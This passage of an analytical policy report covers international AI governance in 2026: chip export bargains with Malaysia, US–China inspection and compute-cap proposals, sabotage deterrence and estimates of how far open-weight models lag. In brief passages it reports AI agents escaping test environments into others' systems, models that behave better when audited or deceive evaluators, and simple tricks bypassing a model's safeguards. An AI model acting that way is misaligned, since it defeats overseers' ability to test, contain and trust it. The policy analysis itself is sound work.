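O'Keefe also wants recipients to help draft the terms from the start, partly because many developing countries think the IAEA's technical aid has fallen short of its promises. The group would still start with the states that control the chip supply. Hatz notes that such clubs risk deepening the division between states with the technology and those without it, a criticism others have made of the nuclear regime. O'Keefe expects China to offer aid with fewer rules, which could attract discontented states.

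### What other governments ask for

The clearest statement of what these governments want is a joint appeal that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain, but also Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

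Norway and Finland asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with outside evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted countries in every region to have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability. Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

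The signatories wanted all this to happen "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They did not ask for frontier weights or a fixed supply of chips, and they did not offer to give anything up. Their demands apply mostly to the companies and governments that already lead in AI.

Neither the United States nor China signed the call for global oversight. Britain and France didn't sign either, and the document is not binding and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Within a week, Trump and Xi had agreed on their own dialogue and incident channel. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary in India's Tribune, complains that the middle powers want an arrangement open to everyone while the two leading powers have built "a private room for themselves".

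India did not sign either, nor did Japan or South Korea. A commentary in The Tribune suggests that India prefers to keep its options open, since it belongs to the American supply-chain framework, stays out of WAICO and has argued that governance must not freeze the capability gap. The commentary advises India to use the competition between Washington and Beijing while it lasts, and to help define terms such as "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two leaders settle them. That is sensible advice for a country of India's size, but a smaller state has less to bargain with.

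Some governments want assurance of supply more than capability. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister compares computing power to the emergency supplies that Finland keeps. She argues that a country should know who controls anything essential and what happens if it loses access, and adds that this has nothing to do with racing for frontier AI. A government that thinks this way could accept a limit on training in exchange for fairly little, provided it believed the promise of supply.

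### Malaysia's side of the bargain

Malaysia is a harder test than Qatar because Washington suspects it of letting chips through to China. It is one of the five countries the November rule added to the licensing list. Of the five, only Singapore had been among the first to sign the September appeal.

Malaysia has responded publicly by cooperating. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced plans to install 3,000 Huawei AI processors, but the ministry withdrew the statement almost at once. That July the government began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. In November 2026 the trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

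Under the new rule, Malaysian data centres that want more American chips have to limit their Chinese business or seek a licence for it. Chinese demand helped build the industry in the southern state of Johor, so this could be expensive.

In return, Malaysia can keep buying the best chips under licence and keep American data centres on its territory, with the construction work and some skilled jobs. But American-owned companies are exempt from the licence requirement. YTL, a Malaysian group that runs Nvidia chips in Johor and has trained a Malay-language model, would need a licence where Microsoft would not. A bargain that puts local companies at a disadvantage in their own country is unlikely to persuade them to stop looking for Chinese suppliers.

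The United States has several ways to cut off Malaysia's access to AI. It could refuse licences for new chips, and the chips Malaysia already has would fall behind within a few years. It can also restrict the use of installed chips, because the rule still applies after delivery. Sellers must now warn their customers of this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system and blacklisting of the companies involved. A Malaysian bank that uses an American model could lose access even faster, as foreign users of Fable 5 did in June.

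Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to Malaysia while supply continues and 2 after a cut-off, and that relying on Chinese customers and technology is worth 6. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the value left after a cut-off matters. Cooperation is better only if the chance of a cut-off is below 50 per cent. If some guarantee raised the value after a cut-off from 2 to 5, Malaysia could accept a chance of up to 80 per cent.

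The IAEA offers a guarantee of this kind for nuclear fuel. It keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons, and Norway and the United Arab Emirates helped pay for it. Valtonen acknowledges that computing power is harder to store because chips age. A compute reserve would have to consist of capacity in working data centres in several countries, and it would not reassure these states if the US government could order it shut off.

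Simpler promises would help sooner. The United States could publish the grounds for a cut-off, give several months' notice except in an emergency, and promise not to interfere with chips it has already approved. It could also give compliant Malaysian companies the same exemption it gives American ones. A commitment in a statute would be worth more than one in a regulation, because the administration that wrote the November rule also rescinded its predecessor's.

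Malaysia also has to make its promise believable, and disclosing power use is a good start. An H100 and its share of the servers and cooling draw roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a data centre that declares 10,000 of them should use about 14 megawatts when busy. If it uses 7, half of the chips may be idle, or they may have left the country. Power use doesn't reveal who the customers are, so Malaysian officials would also have to find out who owns the shell companies that rent the machines, and tell Washington when an owner is Chinese.

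## Limiting the leaders: agreements between the United States and China

The United States can punish Malaysia at little risk to itself for breaking a promise about chips. The United States and China can't punish each other without greater risk, so an agreement between them will last only while both prefer to keep it. Each must also be able to verify that the other is complying, and the inspections this requires may endanger the country being inspected.

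### Why inspection can go too far

States rarely limit their arms by agreement, although a deal would save both sides the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to inspections, which can show that a state is complying but also reveal information that would help the inspectors' government in a war or an arms race. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by allowing inspections. In their model, if inspections had no side effects, some level of inspection would support a deal however tempting it was to cheat.

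A deal therefore has to let inspectors see enough that cheating is not worth the risk, but not so much that their government would gain more from exploiting what it has learned than from keeping the deal.

A hypothetical example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 in each period, has a 20 per cent chance of success and would be worth 30 if it succeeded. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. The deal is worth 10, which the cheating state loses if the programme succeeds or if inspectors find it first. If inspectors catch an unfinished programme with probability *τ*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*τ*). This loss is at least 5, enough to deter cheating, when *τ* is at least 0.375.

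Suppose inspectors who could catch more than 60 per cent of programmes would know enough to make an attack worthwhile. Any level of inspection between 37.5 and 60 per cent would then support a deal. If the programme's chance of success rose to 30 per cent, inspectors would have to catch 71 per cent, which is above the 60 per cent limit, so no deal would be possible. This makes a fast-moving technology harder to limit, and AI moves very quickly. Inspection can be lighter if the limit leaves both sides well armed, because a state that secretly adds one warhead to a hundred gains much less than one that secretly builds its first.

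### Three arms races

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction involved Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to prove that Iraq had no weapons would also have shown his enemies how to reach him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

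Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships but failed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to detect cheating. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have kept track of them. Britain refused inspections because they would have exposed how little war material it had in stock. Ministers particularly wanted to hide this "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty called it, from France, which Britain had promised to defend.

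In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which sat on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. This proposal made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 possible.

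These three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem has mattered in some very large rivalries. But the cases don't show how often it was decisive. Some of the talks might have failed anyway because one side wanted superiority.

### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

A frontier training run, like a battleship, is large enough to be seen from outside. With the chips and efficiency assumed earlier for the November rule, a run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days needs about 33,000 H100s, which draw about 46 megawatts, including cooling. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 330 chips and less than half a megawatt, and would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Each government could therefore find the other's largest sites without help, but not the small ones.

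Even at a large site, satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers. According to Daley, a monitor trying to find out might ask for the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are, the network traffic and details of the training job. This information could also show the monitor's government how fast its rival can mobilise computing power in a crisis, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings do national security work. If a company and an army share a data centre, even a record of when other work displaced the company's jobs could reveal a military operation.

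AI increases the amount of information that leaks through compliance records. Software can combine routine records with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. A government can also store the records and analyse them again when it has a better model.

Daley proposes that negotiators design monitoring so that the inspected side can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The closest thing to the INF sensor would be a chip that proves cryptographically that a computing job stayed below a limit, without revealing what the job was. Nobody yet knows whether a determined state could fake such a proof.

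Another option is to keep inspectors out of military sites altogether. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. For AI, inspectors could track every new chip from the factory and subtract those they counted in civilian data centres. The remainder would be the most the armed forces could have bought, though each side would still learn roughly how much military computing power the other had.

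Any of these schemes would leave some uncertainty, and politicians would have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political rather than technical choices. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that required inspectors.

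### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a plan for regular talks published in the newsletter Sinocism.

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026:

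- **Beijing, May.** The leaders chartered joint boards on trade and investment. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal summit outcome, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.
- **Washington, September.** A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.
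- **Shenzhen, 19 November.** The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the understanding also included other safeguards.

These commitments concern what a state does with AI or tells the other side about it, but none limits a state's AI capabilities, for example by capping how many chips it may have or how strong a model it may train.

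Limits on conduct can still prevent a war. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, after years of dangerous manoeuvres and some collisions. The agreement made accidents less likely without reducing either fleet. A crisis channel for AI could help in a similar way if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* considers crisis communication the most feasible area for cooperation, and points out that agents from several American companies had already escaped their test environments and reached other people's systems.

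But the wording is loose. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

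In a single interview, Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding at one point as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". The narrower description could leave out most uses of AI in a war. Compliance would also be almost impossible to check, because an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is, in a sense, involved in the decision.

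On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips. Bessent defended both policies, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. The United States was therefore negotiating with China over conduct while trying on its own to limit China's capability. This approach can work for now, but it gives China little reason to believe that an American proposal for a joint limit on capability would be fair.

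### A verified cap on training compute

The most detailed proposal for limiting capability comes from Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the training of stronger general-purpose models until it was safe to continue. The main steps are:

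1. Governments start by exchanging information and building confidence, since past arms control also came in stages.
2. They locate existing AI chips and move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored data centre.
3. They track new chips from the factory, so that only monitored data centres receive them.
4. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ can go ahead under supervision, with inspectors checking that developers use only approved methods.
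5. They restrict research that would make the cap useless, such as more efficient training methods or ways to spread one run across many small sites.

People could go on using existing models. The cap is well under a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs at the start of 2026, and roughly a third of what DeepSeek's V3 needed in 2024. A cluster just small enough to avoid monitoring would take about five years to reach the cap.

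A low cap leaves a margin for error, because someone who secretly exceeded it by a little would still have a weaker model than those already in use. The margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient, so the proposal also restricts research.

The inspectors would work for a technical body staffed by the member states. They would have to see where the chips are, what each large cluster is doing and what researchers are working on. Barnett notes that if governments didn't trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it, though they would lose the services those chips provide. He also cites the American–Soviet START treaties as evidence that rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive inspection.

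The agreement could fail because a state hides chips or keeps inspectors out of its military data centres. A state could also announce that it is leaving and start training. The agreement's methods for detecting secret violations can't stop this, so the members would need a threat strong enough to deter it.

Allowing people to use existing models depends on the assumption that none of them is capable enough to help build a much stronger successor. That assumption became less certain in 2026, when Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research. If existing models can do most of the research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them as well as how companies train new ones.

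Opponents in the United States also expect China to cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, argues that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement, and that AI agreements would probably disadvantage the United States. This is a good argument against relying on Chinese promises, but a weaker one against an agreement with inspectors in the data centres, which would let the United States respond to a violation without waiting for a tribunal.

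Daley considers a more modest agreement in which each country declares any training run above a threshold in advance and lets a joint secretariat monitor it. Neither country would have to stop training, and each would get warning of what the other was building. This warning is useful if neither expects a short lead to become permanent, but a leading country that did expect this would have no reason to warn the other. The secretariat would need much the same equipment as it would to enforce a cap, so the scheme would also test whether a cap could work. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the new dialogue to prepare such verification measures.

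### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang expect states to restrain each other without a treaty. They argue that a great power would see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival and would disable the project. It could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres or power stations. They expect this threat to deter both sides from trying, and call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

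IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reduces the argument to three claims and reviews the evidence for each. This helps because deterrence needs three things to go right in turn: the rival's spies have to recognise the project in time, its leaders have to be willing to attack, and the attack has to work. If each has a 70 per cent chance, the threat succeeds only 34 per cent of the time. Suppose a state gains 10 points from winning the race, loses 5 if its project is sabotaged and gains 3 from holding back. It will race unless it thinks sabotage has at least a 47 per cent chance of succeeding.

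The hardest part of MAIM may be recognising when a rival's AI project warrants an attack. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that MAIM has an observability problem, because a government watching chips and buildings could miss a breakthrough in algorithms or mistake ordinary progress for one. A model might cross the critical line during a routine experiment, which would be harder to notice than a nuclear attack. Defenders reply that states already spy on AI laboratories and that nuclear deterrence worked with vague red lines too. That is true, but although vague red lines discouraged attacks during the Cold War, under MAIM a government could launch an attack because it wrongly believed a rival had crossed one.

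Sabotage may also achieve little. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an attack that crashes the system may set them back only a few hours. Destroying the building sets them back further, but they can rent or build another one. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme. Several scholars have concluded that the raid made Saddam more determined to build nuclear weapons.

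The theory is more convincing as a description of what a frightened government might do than as a plan for stability. It also makes inspections harder to accept. The records that would prove compliance with a compute cap show where the chips are and how they are powered and cooled, which is information a saboteur needs. If China expects the United States to attack its data centres, it has the same reason to keep inspectors out that Saddam had. But a cap needs some threat against open violators, and Barnett accepts that in extreme cases this might mean military force. Governments would have to reserve that threat for open violations and say so clearly.

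### An audited framework

Governments could also let development continue under rules and have auditors check that companies follow them. After making a game-theory case for restraint, Martin and Kelly turned to institutions in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), which Just Security published the day before the Shenzhen meeting.

Under such a framework, the United States and China might agree on a list of dangerous capabilities and on what a developer must do when a model shows one, such as pausing training or tightening security. Each country would audit its own companies and send the other a summary. Foreign inspectors might never need to enter a laboratory, so the risk of exposing secrets would be much smaller than under a cap.

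The auditors would still need extensive access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed putting an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with continuing access to its training systems, and setting checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. This would catch problems that a test just before release could miss.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists several of the dangers that worry American companies, including models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that binding rules let Chinese regulators inspect training data and algorithms but give outside evaluators no continuing role during development. These rules cover only companies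 that offer AI services to the public, so they would not apply to a model built only for the army.

An audited framework therefore depends on whether each government believes the other's auditors. An American official has little reason to trust a report from an evaluator whom Beijing can fire, and a Chinese official may think the same about a report from a company that Washington pays for military work. Exchanging auditors would help but would bring back the risk of espionage. The two countries could instead have their evaluators test the same released models and compare the results, which would at least show whether their methods agree.

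The tests may also miss dangerous capabilities. If auditors recognise a dangerous capability 90 per cent of the time and five models have one, there is a 41 per cent chance that they will miss it in at least one model. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better during the audit than afterwards. Auditors also see only declared projects, so a government worried about a secret military programme would still need spies or chip tracking.

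This is the easiest of the three approaches to begin, and it limits capability the least. It would probably do more to prevent accidents than to slow a race.

### Whether only equals can agree

Arms control between unequal powers has a mixed record, though strategists often claim that it works only between equals. They argue that the stronger side sees no reason to give up its lead and the weaker side won't accept permanent inferiority. Salib argues that China won't accept permanent inferiority.

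| Agreement | Were the parties equal? | How they checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Versailles limits on Germany, 1919** | No, the victors imposed them | Allied inspectors in Germany | Germany rearmed after the inspectors left |
| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922** | No, Japan accepted three battleships for every five American and five British ones | Spies and newspapers | Held until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
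| **SALT I, 1972** | Roughly | Satellites | Both sides largely kept to it |
| **INF Treaty, 1987** | Yes, neither could keep any of the missiles | Inspectors and sensors | Lasted until 2019, when the United States left, accusing Russia of cheating |
| **Iran nuclear deal, 2015** | No | International inspectors at civilian sites | The United States left in 2018 |

SALT I and the INF Treaty support the claim, though equality did not mean equal numbers of missiles. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based long-range missiles and the United States 1,054, because the Americans were ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

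Under the Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States or Britain because it would have fallen further behind in an open race with the United States, and because the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams and knew the smallest fleet it would accept. Many Japanese naval officers resented the limit, and Japan eventually abandoned the treaty. But it still limited battleship construction for over a decade, which would be a very long time in AI.

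The Versailles limits on Germany and the Iran nuclear deal show that unequal agreements can also work for a while under pressure. By British and French accounts, the inspections in Germany were effective. But both agreements lasted only as long as the stronger side upheld them. Nobody could impose similar inspections on China.

The five agreements suggest, though they are too few to settle the question, that a state will accept a lower limit if it gets something in return and would do worse without a deal. China might accept a cap that left the United States with more chips if Washington sold it enough chips to run existing models. It would be much less likely to accept such a cap if the current export controls stayed in place.

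Daley points to a harder problem. Nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable to each other, and a government that thinks winning the AI race would give it a lasting monopoly does not have that reason to stop racing.

Timing may matter as much as equality. Vaynman (2026) argues that arms control agreements between adversaries become possible when domestic politics are uncertain, as during a change of leader. States that had relied on informal understandings then write them down with light monitoring, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspection. If this is right, officials should have the technical work ready before such a moment.

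### Which losses of control are reversible

Waiting for a better moment is reasonable only if governments' options will still be available then. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| How hard to reverse | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Reversible** | States refuse inspections; AI companies gain too much political influence; nobody is willing to enforce the rules; someone defeats the monitoring equipment |
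| **Difficult** | Chips spread too widely to track; more countries learn to make them; developers learn to train across many small sites; society comes to depend on AI |
| **Almost impossible** | Training becomes far more efficient; someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one |

Most of the reversible losses are political, since a government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year. The nearly irreversible losses involve knowledge or finished models. Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't reassure a rival, because nobody has found a way to prove that every copy has been deleted. Training leaves copies on many machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

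Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt to frontier development, and the ratings are his judgements rather than measurements. He also argues that governments should act early because nobody can tell where the point of no return is. That argument has some force, but it could have been made equally well in any earlier year, so a government can't use it to decide how much to give up now. Limits can also follow an irreversible discovery. Nobody could unlearn how to build an atomic bomb after 1945, yet the main nuclear agreements came decades later. Barnett's best reply is that a bomb needs scarce material, while a finished model can run on a few chips.

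His recommendations are easier to accept than a halt, because most would be useful even to a government that never wanted one. They include tracking chips, developing monitoring equipment, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities and exchanging information with China about large data centres. He also advises governments to offer cloud access to chips instead of selling them to many small buyers, to keep the hardware in a few large places where inspectors could later find it.

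The November chip rule works against that last recommendation in China's case. Chinese developers who rent chips in Malaysia use machines that American officials can locate and can monitor with the operator's help. If the rule drives those developers to Huawei chips in Chinese data centres, it may slow them for several years, but the United States would need the Chinese government's permission to see what they were training.

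## Judging whether the controls work

Whether the November chip rule succeeds depends on what the American government wanted from it. A control on AI could have any of four aims:

- to keep down the number of states that have a capability
- to lengthen the lag between the leader and a rival
- to hold down a rival's total computing capacity
- to give defenders time to prepare before attackers catch up

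A policy can achieve one of these and fail at another. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study of the whole AI supply chain for Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud computing, but that China has drawn level in models. By that account, the chip controls seem to have met the aim of limiting China's capacity but not the aim of keeping Chinese models behind.

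The number of states with the capability depends on whether one counts those that build the models or those that can use them. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every model that has topped its capabilities index since 2023. But anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a government that has never trained a model can now have one about as good as the best that American companies were selling in early September.

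The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which can build complete exploits by itself, gained time but did not keep that capability scarce. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, puts about five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and an open-weight Chinese model that could do the same. Simple tricks got past the Chinese model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. Anthropic has an interest in showing that a rival is careless, but the five-month estimate rests mostly on public dates.

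### How analysts measure the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take the score of a Chinese or open-weight model and look up when an American or closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The 29-day increase doesn't mean that Kimi got worse, because on this measure the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops.

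Other estimates use the same idea with different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, combines short hacking tasks with attacks on simulated networks. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, from the American government's AI testing centre, names the American model that each Chinese result most resembles. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, looked at the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes the Mozilla estimate and notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models.

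| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model with public closed ones, overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open with closed models, overall | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open with closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| NIST, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| AISI, 2026 | Two open models with closed ones, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
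| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Trump, September 2026 | No method given | 12 to 18 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came first in a ranking of website code based on people's votes, but solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

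Kimi K3 also did badly at hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a test that gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on average and never gained full control of the target. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, scored 76.2 per cent and gained full control 20 times.

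I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between Raschka's three months and Barry's six or seven. It suggests that Chinese models lag further in cybersecurity than in general, but NIST found the reverse for GLM-5.2.

Tuning models to public benchmarks, or to very similar questions, makes the lag look shorter. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on those with secret questions. Some of that difference may be because the secret tests cover different skills. Changing the tests can also change the result. On another Artificial Analysis index, the best open model trailed by 3 points at the start of September. Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model was 18 points behind by late November, but Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in between and the American companies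 had released stronger models.

Unreleased models, by contrast, make the measured lag too short, because most of these methods count from public release. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind Claude Fable 5, which was released on 9 June. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a restricted model of the same class, on 7 April. If Mythos Preview would have scored as well as Fable 5, the true lag was 240 days.

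Unreleased models could explain Trump's figure only if American companies' private models were about nine months better than the ones they sell, and in the Mythos case the difference was two months. American officials haven't agreed with one another either. In 2025, David Sacks put the lead at three to six months in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying six to nine months, which he used to argue that every month counts. These figures have no method behind them, so they are better evidence of what officials want to argue than of how far China lags.

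### What a month of lag is worth

Analysts often combine chips and better methods into one quantity, effective compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of *g* each year, the frontier has *g*^(*L*/12) times as much as a state *L* months behind.

| Yearly growth at the frontier | Gap at 3 months | Gap at 6 months | Gap at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
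| 10 times | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |

If progress speeds up, as it has, the gap in capabilities widens even when the lag stays at six months. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but adds that "the months are denser now".

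AISI's cybersecurity figures show how much it can matter whether the lag is measured in time or in capability. AISI's estimate of how far open models lag fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. But its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double also fell, from 8 months to 4.7. Taking the middle of each range, open models went from 8 months behind, or one doubling, to 5.5 months behind, or nearly 1.2 doublings. They may therefore have fallen further behind in capability even though the lag in months shrank. A hospital that needs to patch its systems has two and a half months less to do so, while an intelligence agency comparing itself with a rival cares more about the gap in capability.

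Extrapolating the trends is risky. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. I doubt the rates will hold, because a follower that learns partly from the leader's models has less to learn from them as it catches up.

### Having a model and having the chips to run it

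A state can have a good model but too few chips to use it widely. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up for serving it uses at least 64 chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. Any government can find 64 chips for an intelligence unit, but running the model for a whole civil service, or running thousands of copies to do research, takes a national supply of chips.

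By that measure the United States is much further ahead than the lag suggests. Epoch AI used customs and production records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. If both countries had the same model and used their chips equally well, the United States could run about seven copies for every one that China could run.

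The American share of new supply has also grown. It was 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to an investment newsletter's account of the same data (Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*). China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, but its chips were weaker.

These shares are an imperfect measure of success. They count chips by location, so a chip in Johor that a Chinese company rents counts as Malaysian. They also rely on rated performance, which may differ from performance in practice. And a small share of a fast-growing total can still be a lot. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a country with a constant 10 per cent share would get 2.5 times as much new capacity each year. Holding China to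 a small, constant share would therefore be enough if Washington wants to stay ahead, but not if it wants to keep China's computing power below a fixed level.

### What China would have built without controls

Nobody can observe how China would have progressed if it had been free to buy any chip after 2022, so the effect of the controls is hard to measure. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that despite the controls, the American lead on Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer, fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. The controls didn't stop China from narrowing the gap on that measure, but they may still have had an effect, because without them China might have narrowed it sooner or overtaken the United States.

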